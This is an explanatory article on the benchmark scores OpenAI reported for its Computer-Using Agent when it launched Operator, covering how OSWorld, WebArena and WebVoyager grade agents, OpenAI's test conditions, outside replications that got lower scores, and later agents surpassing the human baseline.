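# OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent benchmark scores at the Operator launch

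## What did OpenAI report at the launch, and how were the scores measured?

Operator was an OpenAI product that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The user typed a request, such as a grocery order or a restaurant booking, and Operator worked through ordinary websites by clicking, scrolling and typing. OpenAI released it on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to its Pro plan as a research preview, an early version with acknowledged limits. OpenAI moved Operator into ChatGPT that July, according to an update later added to the top of its launch-day post, *Introducing Operator* (2025).

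Operator ran on a model called the Computer-Using Agent (CUA). The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the product, says CUA was built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images as well as text, and trained further in two ways. Supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples, taught it to read a screen and click in the right place. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results, taught it to plan and recover from mistakes. CUA worked only from the picture on the screen, using a virtual mouse and keyboard, whereas many earlier agents worked from a web page's underlying code.

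OpenAI's research announcement, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), describes the model as working in a three-step loop. The surrounding software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model. The model then produces a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words, based on the current and earlier screenshots and the actions so far. It then issues an action, such as a click or typed text. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges that the task is finished or that it needs the user, for instance to enter a password.

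The step limit is the maximum number of actions an agent may take on one task. The harness is the software, prompts and settings used to run a model on a benchmark, so a score always reflects the model and the harness together.

### The benchmarks

OpenAI reported the agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completed, on OSWorld, WebArena and WebVoyager. Each benchmark has its own test of completion, and these tests differ a good deal.

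OSWorld covers a whole desktop. *OSWORLD*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes 369 tasks for a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks involve common programs such as Chrome, the Thunderbird mail client and the LibreOffice suite, and 101 of them require more than one program. In one task, the agent must delete any cookies that Amazon might have saved. When the agent stops, a script extracts the browser's cookie data and checks that nothing from amazon.com remains. The score depends only on the final state. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that an agent therefore loses no points for reaching that state in an unintended way. A partly achieved goal can earn a fraction of a point.

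Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they require a feature that the program lacks, and an agent scores on them by declaring them infeasible. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would therefore score 8.1%. For comparison, the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 scored 12.24%.

OSWorld's human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. People who use LibreOffice every day might well beat this human baseline. All the OSWorld figures in this section are for the original benchmark, before XLANG Lab, which maintains it, fixed more than 300 issues.

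*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a code host, all filled with data from real sites. Researchers host the copies themselves and can reset them, so two agents tested a year apart face the same pages. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with the blanks filled in different ways. One task is to ask on the forum whether you need a car in New York City. The grading program finds the newest post, checks from its address that it is in the right subforum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. For tasks that end in an answer, the program compares the agent's reply with a reference. Some replies must match exactly, others need only contain the reference, and for the loosest kind GPT-4 decides whether the two mean the same thing.

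Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 WebArena tasks, each from a different template, and completed 78.24%. Half of their failures were slips such as giving a distance when the question asked for travel time, or leaving part of a form blank. This baseline is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, since Xie and colleagues' own testers completed about 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks they were given.

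*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on the live web with 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. It leaves out sites that require a login. A typical task is to find the Smart Folio for iPad on Apple's site and check where the nearest pickup is to a given zip code. Prices and stock change, and only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer that He and colleagues considered stable even in the short term, so they relied mainly on human judges. They also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as a substitute. Given all the screenshots and the agent's answer, GPT-4V agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time. They did not measure how well people do the tasks themselves.

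### The scores

OpenAI compared CUA with earlier agents that also operate any program through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and with earlier agents made only for browsing the web.

| Benchmark | CUA | Best earlier computer-use agent | Best earlier web agent | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

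CUA scored well above other general agents on every benchmark. Against specialist web agents, it led by one point on WebArena and tied on WebVoyager. OpenAI did not name the specialists in the table, but Steel.dev's *WebArena*, a public leaderboard, lists Jace.AI's agent AWA-1.5 at 57.14%, which is consistent with the specialist score on that benchmark. The product post announced new records on both web benchmarks, but the WebVoyager claim is true only if specialist web agents are excluded. CUA may even have been behind on WebVoyager, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* gives a score of up to 90.5% for Google's Project Mariner.

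As a rough measure of the remaining gap, CUA's score was 53% of the human score on OSWorld (38.1 / 72.4) and 74% on WebArena (58.1 / 78.2). The WebArena figure drops to 66% if the human score is taken as the 88% that Xie and colleagues measured, instead of 78.2%.

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that could have been written, so its scores depend partly on chance. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For OSWorld, where p = 0.381 and n = 369, this is 0.025. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 5 points either way, so the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 33% to 43%. The sixteen-point lead over the previous best is far too large to be due to sampling error. For WebArena, the same formula gives a margin of about 3.4 points, and the true margin is probably wider because tasks from one template resemble each other, so a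 one-point lead there is very weak evidence of a real difference.

### The protocol

Sampling error does not reflect OpenAI's choices about the test conditions. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), a six-page note from the month of the launch, lists those choices.

CUA had one attempt at each task, a measure called pass@1. This is stricter than allowing several attempts. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task would pass about 66% of the time if it needed only one success in three attempts (1 − 0.7³). OpenAI set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0.6. Two runs of the same task can differ at that setting, so a second run of the whole benchmark would probably have produced a slightly different score. The default step limit was 200 on all three benchmarks.

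On WebArena, OpenAI added a page of tips for each website to the prompt. Some tips cover how to use the site, such as which menu of the shop's administration pages produces sales reports. Others specify the answer format, such as writing a distance as "5km", without a space, and a phone number without a country code. When the grader looks for an exact string, a correct answer in the wrong format fails, so these formatting tips can raise the score without making the agent better at using a website. A few tips come close to knowledge of the benchmark itself, such as the one saying that a task on the code host that mentions the branch "main" often means "master".

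OpenAI said it gave CUA these instructions because the model might not know the particular sites and needed to know the expected format. It credited the idea to an earlier paper. The practice is reasonable, since anyone who deployed an agent on a company's internal site would write similar instructions. But the 58.1% is the score of CUA with notes on each site, while the students who supplied the human baseline had general rules and apparently no comparable notes.

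A single sentence in a prompt can change a model's score. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on WebArena with and without an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. With the instruction, the model recognised 77.78% of the impossible tasks, up from 44.44% without it. But it also gave up on many feasible tasks, and its overall score was 11.70%, compared with 14.41% without the instruction. OpenAI's prompts for WebArena and OSWorld both include a similar instruction, but it is unknown whether this helped or hurt CUA.

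OpenAI used the same OSWorld prompt for every task, changing only the task description. The prompt supplied passwords, told the model to stay on any website already open, and recommended copying and pasting over reading and retyping. The last instruction addressed a weakness that OpenAI had found in safety tests for the system card, where the model almost always read long strings such as API keys off the screen and typed them out, with errors. OpenAI also moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left edge of the screen to the right because this improved performance "slightly". The prompt also told the model that nobody would be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation. This was necessary because the benchmark has no user to reply, but the agent that scored 38.1% therefore behaved differently from the product, which was supposed to check with the user before sending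 an email or placing an order.

WebVoyager had no added hints, but its score depended on OpenAI's choice of GPT-4o as the judge. He and colleagues had already found GPT-4o lenient. For an agent running on GPT-4V, human judges counted 59.1% of tasks as successes, GPT-4V counted 57.1% and GPT-4o 63.0%. For an agent running on GPT-4o, the gap between the two automatic judges was wider, with 55.5% from GPT-4V and 64.1% from GPT-4o. He and colleagues saw each model favour agents built on itself, which is relevant to CUA because it is descended from GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges, corrected for chance, was slightly better than GPT-4V's (0.72 against 0.70).

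OpenAI also removed 35 WebVoyager tasks that no longer worked. If it started with the full 643, 608 remained, and 87% of those is about 529 successes. If all 35 had stayed in and counted as failures, the score would have been 82%. Removing them was reasonable, since nobody can complete a broken task. But other teams tested at other times and dropped other tasks, and OpenAI warned that results "may not be directly comparable". That warning also applies to the tie at 87.0%.

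### More steps, higher scores

The step limit probably mattered more on OSWorld than any hint in the prompt. Xie and colleagues had allowed their agents 15 steps, which they thought enough for most tasks. OpenAI allowed 200 and published a chart of CUA's success rate against the limit, on a logarithmic scale, with the results of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked for comparison. CUA's success rate rose with the limit. OpenAI called this test-time scaling, meaning that the same model does better when it can use more computation on a task.

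*Agent S2* (2025), a paper on a rival agent, reports scores for both models at lower step limits. CUA scored 19.7% with 15 steps and 32.6% with 50. Combined with the launch score, these figures imply that CUA gained roughly 7 points per doubling of the limit from 15 to 50 steps, and under 3 points per doubling from 50 to 200.

*Agent S2* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld with 15 steps and 22.0% with 50. The second score matches the "previous best" in OpenAI's table, so the table seems to compare CUA at 200 steps with a competitor at 50. At 50 steps each, CUA's lead shrinks from 16 points to less than 11, which is still substantial. At 15 steps each, the lead is under 5 points, about the size of the sampling error. CUA would not have held the record at 15 steps, because it falls just below Agent S, a 2024 system that scored 20.6% with GPT-4o (though Agent S also received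 a text description of the screen).

*Agent S2* examined why extra steps help, using 29 tasks that its agent failed with 15 steps but completed with 50. Some tasks simply needed more than 15 actions. More often, the agent had taken a wrong route to a button or page and used the extra steps to try another, or had gone back to fix an earlier mistake. The success rate does not account for the number of steps, so a task finished on the 190th action counts the same as one finished on the ninth.

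### Everyday requests and mistakes

OpenAI also ran CUA inside Operator on a handful of requests a customer might make, ten times each. It chose the prompts to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so an average over them would not be meaningful. CUA succeeded all ten times at putting a shopping list into the to-do app Todoist and at building a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits. It found a particular soda deal at Target nine times. It succeeded four times at formatting a short text in an unfamiliar online editor, and three times at finding a Seattle townhouse on Redfin that met a list of conditions.

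In the most telling pair of prompts, OpenAI first asked CUA to use the site Tagvenue to find a London concert hall with 150 seats, parking and wheelchair access under a given price. CUA succeeded in three of ten attempts. When OpenAI reworded the request to spell out the closing time and suggest looking in the site's filters, CUA succeeded in eight of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the WebArena tips were meant to produce the same effect, and an ordinary user of Operator would not usually know which hint to give.

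The system card also reports a separate count of harmful mistakes. OpenAI ran the model, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be easily undone within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. Because the count covers only harmful mistakes, the model may not have completed all of the other 87 tasks.

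OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%. In a test on 607 tasks with risky actions, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The OSWorld prompt switched off these confirmation requests.

### Where each number appeared

OpenAI published all three scores on 23 January 2025 in its research announcement, *Computer-Using Agent*. The product post of the same day claimed record results and the evaluation note described the method, but neither gave any scores. The system card had none of the three at launch. Later accounts often attribute the scores to the wrong document. For example, Steel.dev's leaderboard links CUA's 58.1% on WebArena to the system card, which has never contained that score.

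OpenAI added the OSWorld score to the system card on 11 March 2025, when it began to sell the model to selected developers under the name computer-use-preview. Developers could now run CUA outside a browser, on a whole operating system. OpenAI had presented the 38.1% score as a new state of the art in January, but it now cited the score as a sign that the model was "not yet highly reliable for automating tasks on OS" and recommended human oversight. In May, OpenAI (2025) announced in an addendum to another system card that a model built on the newer o3 was replacing the one in Operator that had earned the launch scores. The developers' version kept its GPT-4o base.

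## Did the scores hold up when others tested Operator?

Outside testers got lower scores than OpenAI did on OSWorld and WebVoyager. CUA completed about 31% of the tasks on the repaired version of OSWorld, compared with OpenAI's 38.1% on the original. On updated versions of WebVoyager, it completed between 61% and 71%, compared with OpenAI's 87%. No tester repeated OpenAI's procedure exactly, so the lower scores do not prove that OpenAI's were wrong. Operator came first among six agents in a harder test on live websites.

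Testers could use CUA through Operator, as subscribers did, or, from March 2025, through computer-use-preview, the version for developers. Operator came with a browser and software that OpenAI had built for the model, while testers who used computer-use-preview had to supply their own.

### OSWorld

By 2025, some graders in the original OSWorld rejected correct work because websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. Other faults had been there from the start. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the grader accepted only one treatment of the empty line between them. Another was to set a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The benchmark listed this as impossible, although an agent could do it by installing an extension.

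XLANG Lab describes the repair in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people worked for two months on more than 300 reported issues, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, partly because scores had come to depend on the speed of the tester's machine. XLANG Lab says it mainly corrected the graders and reworded tasks only when it had to, but Epoch AI says the update changed most of the task instructions. If Epoch AI is right, scores from before and after July 2025 are even less comparable than XLANG Lab suggests.

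XLANG Lab then ran the leading agents itself. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists computer-use-preview at 26.0% with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100. The 100-step score is an average of two runs, and the others are from single runs. The table below compares these scores with the original benchmark scores and includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which XLANG Lab ran at the same time.

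| Step limit | CUA, original OSWorld | CUA, OSWorld-Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.7% | 26.0% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| 50 | 32.6% | 31.3% | 26.0% | 35.8% |
| 100 | 36.4% | 30.5% | 28% | 35.6% |
| 200 | 38.1% | – | – | – |

The original scores at 15 and 50 steps come from *Agent S2*. The 100-step scores are less certain. They come from *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, in which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces ByteDance's description of a rival model, and it is unclear who measured them.

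The step limit, the most obvious difference between the two tests, probably explains little of the gap in scores. OpenAI allowed 200 steps and XLANG Lab allowed 100. If the 36.4% score at 100 steps is right, the second hundred steps added less than two points on the original benchmark, while XLANG Lab's score was 7.6 points below OpenAI's. In XLANG Lab's runs, CUA scored no higher with 100 steps than with 50.

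Chance is not a good explanation either. The two versions share most of their tasks, so an unlucky selection would have lowered both scores. The same agent's score can also change from run to run, but Yutori lists a standard deviation of only 0.9 points for CUA's two runs at 100 steps. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a similar spread for another agent, which scored 33.9%, 35.0% and 35.8% in three runs. That agent completed 45.1% of the tasks at least once, so its results on individual tasks varied much more than its total.

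The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that harder tasks do not explain CUA's lower score at 50 steps on OSWorld-Verified, the revised benchmark. Claude scored about 12 points higher on it than on the original at 15 steps and about 10 points higher at 50, as one would expect if the repair mostly removed graders that rejected correct work. CUA gained 6 points at 15 steps and lost 1 at 50. At 50 steps, CUA led Claude by 6.6 points on the original benchmark but trailed it by 4.5 on the repaired one.

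This makes the harness and the prompt plausible causes. XLANG Lab wrote its own harness for CUA, drawing on OpenAI's sample code and the earlier project Computer Agent Arena, and says it calibrated the agents in preliminary experiments. OpenAI had tuned its own setup, including the position of the dock. One possible problem is CUA's requests for confirmation, which OpenAI's prompt had switched off. If a harness treats such a request as the end of the attempt, the task fails regardless of the step limit. That would fit the flat scores between 50 and 100 steps, but nobody has shown that it happened. The model OpenAI sold to developers may also have differed from the version it tested in January.

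The evidence does not separate these causes. Separating them would require running the same model with the same harness on both the old and new tasks, then running that model on the new tasks with OpenAI's harness.

CUA's success rate also varied widely by type of task. *SCALECUA* (2026) breaks down CUA's overall score of 31.3% with 50 steps. CUA completed 70.8% of the tasks on the operating system itself, such as changing a setting, and 51.0% of those in the code editor and the image editor. It completed 23.0% of those in the LibreOffice programs and 15.8% of those that needed several programs.

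### WebVoyager

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) tested Operator on 535 tasks adapted from WebVoyager. Operator completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 4 points either way, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap, but Akkil and colleagues had deliberately made the test stricter.

Akkil and colleagues began by auditing all 643 original tasks. Many did not say which website the agent had to use, so an agent that failed to find a vegetarian lasagna with zucchini on a recipe site could look for one through a search engine instead. In the new version, the task names the site, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had since passed, and testers had replaced them in different ways. The choice of date affects the difficulty, because an agent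 may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant one. Akkil and colleagues wrote a script that sets each date a fixed number of days ahead.

They also judged about 15% of the original tasks too easy to test a web agent. For example, a language model can probably give the men's 100-metre world record from memory. They replaced these tasks with harder ones, such as finding a figure in an old Adobe earnings release. Two people graded each attempt against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. Under the rules, a person could step in when a site required proof that its visitor was human. An attempt could be retried after an outage, but not after the agent made a mistake or crashed.

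A rough calculation suggests that the change of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap. If CUA had passed all the easy tasks in OpenAI's test, it would have scored about 85% on the rest ((87 − 15) / 85). According to Akkil and colleagues, about 10% of the new tasks need deeper reasoning or more steps. If Operator had failed all of those and scored 85% on the others, its total would have been about 76%. Even on these extreme assumptions, about 8 points of the gap remain. The fixed websites, the human graders and changes to the sites themselves could all have contributed.

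Operator's scores ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. With only 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com score has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, but the gap between the two sites is unlikely to be due to chance. Tasks took from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes, and Operator generally took longer on the ones it failed.

All five authors list an affiliation with Emergence AI, which develops a rival web agent, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They published their criteria, which makes the work easier to check. They don't say when they ran the test, but a sample task includes a date that their script would have generated around 30 April 2025. If they ran the test then, Operator was still using CUA, not its o3-based successor.

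The makers of another rival agent came closer to repeating OpenAI's test. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that computer-use-preview scored 70.9% on WebVoyager, averaged over three runs in October and November 2025. The testers used GPT-4o as the judge, as OpenAI had. They removed about 48 tasks, compared with OpenAI's 35, and updated the dates in another 50. The score is still 16 points below OpenAI's, so strict human grading cannot fully explain outside testers' low scores.

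The step limit was 100, half of OpenAI's, but CUA used only 38 actions on average. The browser may have mattered more. The *Fara-7B* team controlled its browser through Playwright, a tool for automating web pages. OpenAI had used Operator's own browser instead of Playwright's because CUA relied on seeing the address bar and the back and forward buttons. By late 2025, more sites may also have been blocking automated visitors.

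*Fara-7B* also gives a score for plain GPT-4o, CUA's base model. The testers numbered the buttons and links on each page so that GPT-4o could choose a number instead of locating a point on the screen. This way, it scored 65.1%, less than 6 points behind CUA. CUA cost about 91 cents per task, roughly three times as much as GPT-4o.

The lowest outside score is 61.0%, from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. The score appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), which promoted a competing model that Browserbase had worked on with Google. But according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), Browserbase gave each company's model the same tasks and harness on the same day, and people graded the results. The step limit was 75, according to Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents*.

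Google's model also scored lower when Browserbase tested it, at 79.9% against the 88.9% Google had reported, so some drop seems normal when an outsider runs an agent on WebVoyager. But OpenAI's model dropped 26 points and Google's dropped 9. OpenAI's score may have depended more on OpenAI's own set-up, or Browserbase's harness may have suited Google's model, which Browserbase had helped to develop.

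### A harder test on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, doubted that WebVoyager was hard enough to measure progress. They built a simple agent that only searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. OpenAI had also described most of the benchmark's tasks as "relatively simple".

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites, while WebVoyager covers only 15 sites. The simple search agent completed only 22% of a sample of the new tasks. Xue and colleagues gave each agent a starting page and told it not to use Google. At least two people then judged each attempt from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

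Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, the highest score of the six agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 56.3%, and the other four scored between 28% and 31%. Operator's lead over Claude is about as large as the sampling margin on 300 tasks, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but both were clearly ahead of the rest. Operator's score was well below its 87% on WebVoyager, but Browser Use fell much further, from a reported 89% on WebVoyager to 30.0% here.

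Operator completed 83.1% of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, but did much worse on longer ones. It used filters and page search where other agents typed broad keywords, and it often went back to check its work, all of which made it slow. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes. Wrong or missing filters and sorting options accounted for 57.7% of its failures. Xue and colleagues found that it often ignored a price or date limit, or set the wrong range.

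They also checked automatic graders against the human verdicts. WebVoyager's grading method, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreed with people on 76.7% of Operator's attempts, compared with the 85.3% that He and colleagues had found with GPT-4V judging their own agent. The judge often gave credit for work that an agent described in its final message but had not done. Agreement fell further on long attempts, where the judge had to process too many screenshots, and Operator's attempts often produced more than 100.

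Xue and colleagues' grading method, which first selects the important screenshots, agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's attempts when GPT-4o was the judge. It still put Operator's success rate at 71.8%, more than 10 points too high. This suggests that a GPT-4o judge probably inflated OpenAI's launch score of 87%, though not necessarily by the same amount, since both the tasks and the grading procedure were different.

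Two other teams ran computer-use-preview on Online-Mind2Web, with much lower results than Operator's.

| Benchmark | Tester | Agent | Judge | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | OpenAI | CUA in Operator's browser | GPT-4o | 200 | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager, updated | *Fara-7B* | computer-use-preview | GPT-4o | 100 | 70.9% |
| WebVoyager, updated | Browserbase | computer-use-preview | People | 75 | 61.0% |
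| Emergence WebVoyager | Akkil and colleagues | Operator | People | – | 68.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Xue and colleagues | Operator | People | – | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | computer-use-preview | People | 50 | 44.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | *Fara-7B* | computer-use-preview | o4-mini | 100 | 42.9% |

On Online-Mind2Web, Operator scored 17 to 18 points higher than computer-use-preview, the version for developers. The choice of judge explains little of this gap. When o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, judged the attempts using Xue and colleagues' method, Operator scored 58.3%, only 3 points below its score from human judges. Browserbase's limit of 50 steps must have cut off some attempts, given how many steps Operator tended to take, but the *Fara-7B* team allowed 100 and got a similar score. The websites had also changed in the intervening months, but the most likely explanation is that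 CUA worked considerably better inside OpenAI's product than in software that others wrote for it. If so, the low scores for computer-use-preview are better evidence of what developers could expect than of what Operator's users got.

### WebArena

An audit of WebArena's grading program gives some indirect evidence about CUA's 58.1% score. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues collected human verdicts on 1,302 attempts by web agents on five benchmarks, including WebArena. People agreed with 79% of the program's passes on WebArena. But the program also failed many attempts that people considered successful, and these errors were more common than undeserved passes. Xue and colleagues reproduce the results.

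Overall, the program's scoring made agents look worse than they were. People counted 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts as successes, while the program counted 30.8%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 25.6%. Across the four models in the audit, the program underestimated the success rate by an average of 12 percentage points.

CUA was not one of the four, so it would be wrong to add 12 points to its score. OpenAI's tips on answer format should have prevented many such failures, so the program probably underrated CUA less than it underrated the others.

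### What an OSWorld score measures

Even a perfectly repeatable score could mislead if the tasks did not measure computer use. For Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one author inspected every task in a version from after the July 2025 repair, and the other checked a random sample.

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types text commands. In another 30% or so, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can edit the file with a few lines of code. Epoch AI saw some models install software to do this even when their harness gave them no special tool for running code. A model can therefore raise its OSWorld score by becoming a better programmer, without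 getting better at using menus and buttons.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI considers normal for an AI benchmark. In one, the reference answer to a calculation is wrong. In another, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unusable 10% of normal size. In a third, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days, which isn't in the instructions. Even if CUA had failed every defective task, it would have scored only about 42% (38.1 / 0.9) on the rest, so these errors cannot explain most of its failures.

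Ambiguous tasks are harder to count. One task asks the agent to align text boxes on three slides, and Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow. When an instruction is unclear, the score partly measures how well a model guesses what the task writer meant. The benchmark also keeps changing. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab has rewritten about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 update.

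Most tasks need fewer than ten actions, such as a click or a piece of typing, and the median task needs six. Only about 12% need more than 20, and 5% need more than 50. CUA's gains beyond 50 steps on the original benchmark must therefore have come largely from second attempts and corrections, as they did for the agent in *Agent S2*.

Despite these faults, Epoch AI found the tasks realistic on the whole and typical of small jobs people do at a computer. By the time of its review, the best scores had risen from below 10% to almost 70%, and it concluded that much of that rise reflected real improvement at using computers.

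## How do later agents compare with the launch scores?

Later agents quickly passed CUA by a wide margin. On OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, the best single model completed 86.0% of the tasks by August 2026, compared with CUA's 30.5%. Agents passed the human baseline of 72.4% between December 2025 and April 2026, depending on what counts as an agent. On OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with much longer tasks, the best agents still finish no more than half of the tasks.

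### Single models on OSWorld-Verified

A fair comparison with CUA requires the same benchmark and step limit. The table shows official results at 100 steps, as Yutori reproduces them.

| Date of result | Model | Developer | OSWorld-Verified, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CUA (computer-use-preview) | OpenAI | 30.5% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | ByteDance | 53.1% |
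| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 62.9% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 63.3% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 80.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 86.0% |

The scores for CUA and Holo3 are averages of two runs, and the others come from one run each. The dates are for the results, and the models are older. Operator, for example, had been out for six months by July 2025. CUA failed 69.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 failed 14.0%, about a fifth as many. The series cannot start with the launch score of 38.1% because that score came from the original OSWorld.

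Some official results are more independent than others. XLANG Lab normally runs an agent's code itself, but Xie and colleagues say on the benchmark's page that a trusted institution may submit its own records of a run instead. Testers may also leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, since these often fail to start. This makes little difference, as a score of 86.0% on the other 361 tasks would still be 84.1% if all eight counted as failures.

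Developers also publish scores from their own tests. In May 2025, OpenAI put CUA's first successor, a model based on o3, into Operator. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* reports that it beat CUA on both OSWorld and WebArena. That comparison used the original OSWorld, before its repair. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 specifically to operate computer interfaces. Plain o3 scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified at 100 steps, below CUA.

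Operator stopped being a separate product in July 2025, when OpenAI moved it into ChatGPT. By 2026, computer use had become one ability of OpenAI's general models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for one of these models, describes how people use it through ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published results, lists the same score. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's figure of 78.7% for the later GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's figures of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. The official results include no single-model run of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so those two scores rest on OpenAI's own tests. The official score for Claude Fable 5 is one point higher than Anthropic's.

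### When agents passed the human baseline

Many of the highest scores on OSWorld-Verified come from agentic frameworks, which organise one or more models into a larger system. One model may plan the work while another finds where to click. Some frameworks also let the agent run code without going through the screen.

A model can score much higher inside a framework than by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer, a framework that runs code. The gain was larger for o3, which went from 23.0% to 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, a framework with no separate channel for code.

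Simular's Agent S3 chose among ten attempts at each task. With GPT-5, it scored 69.9% in October 2025, compared with an average of 62.6% from a single attempt. In December, a version that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%, just above the human baseline. Choosing among attempts is practical on a virtual machine that the tester can reset, but much less so in a real email account, where each attempt could send a message.

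The official results therefore give three dates for passing the baseline.

| What counts as an agent | First official score above 72.4% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any system, including one that chooses among attempts | 72.6% (Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) | December 2025 |
| A system that can run code but has one attempt | 74.5% (HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5) | February 2026 |
| A single model with one attempt | 73.1% (Kimi K2.6) and 80.4% (Holo3) | April 2026 |

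The last row is the closest match to what OpenAI tested in January 2025. A single model can still open a terminal and type commands, as a person could, but it has no special tool for this. If developers' own figures count, GPT-5.4 moves the date for a single model to March 2026 at the latest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is above the line in Wizwand's listing (72.5%) and below it in the official run (72.1%), a difference of one or two tasks.

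Results this close to the baseline cannot show when agents passed it, because the margin of sampling error for a score near 72% on 369 tasks is about 4.6 points either way. Holo3's 80.4% was the first single-model result clearly above the baseline. By the summer, agents were clearly above it with or without a framework. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that runs code, scored 90.2% in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% by itself a week later.

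The baseline is a weaker standard than the phrase "human level" suggests. Xie and colleagues measured it on the original tasks, before the repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 points higher at 50 steps after the repair. If the students' score had risen by the same amount, the baseline would be about 82%, and the first official single-model scores above it would be those of Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) and Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. This is only an illustration, because it is unclear how many of the students' failures were caused by grader errors.

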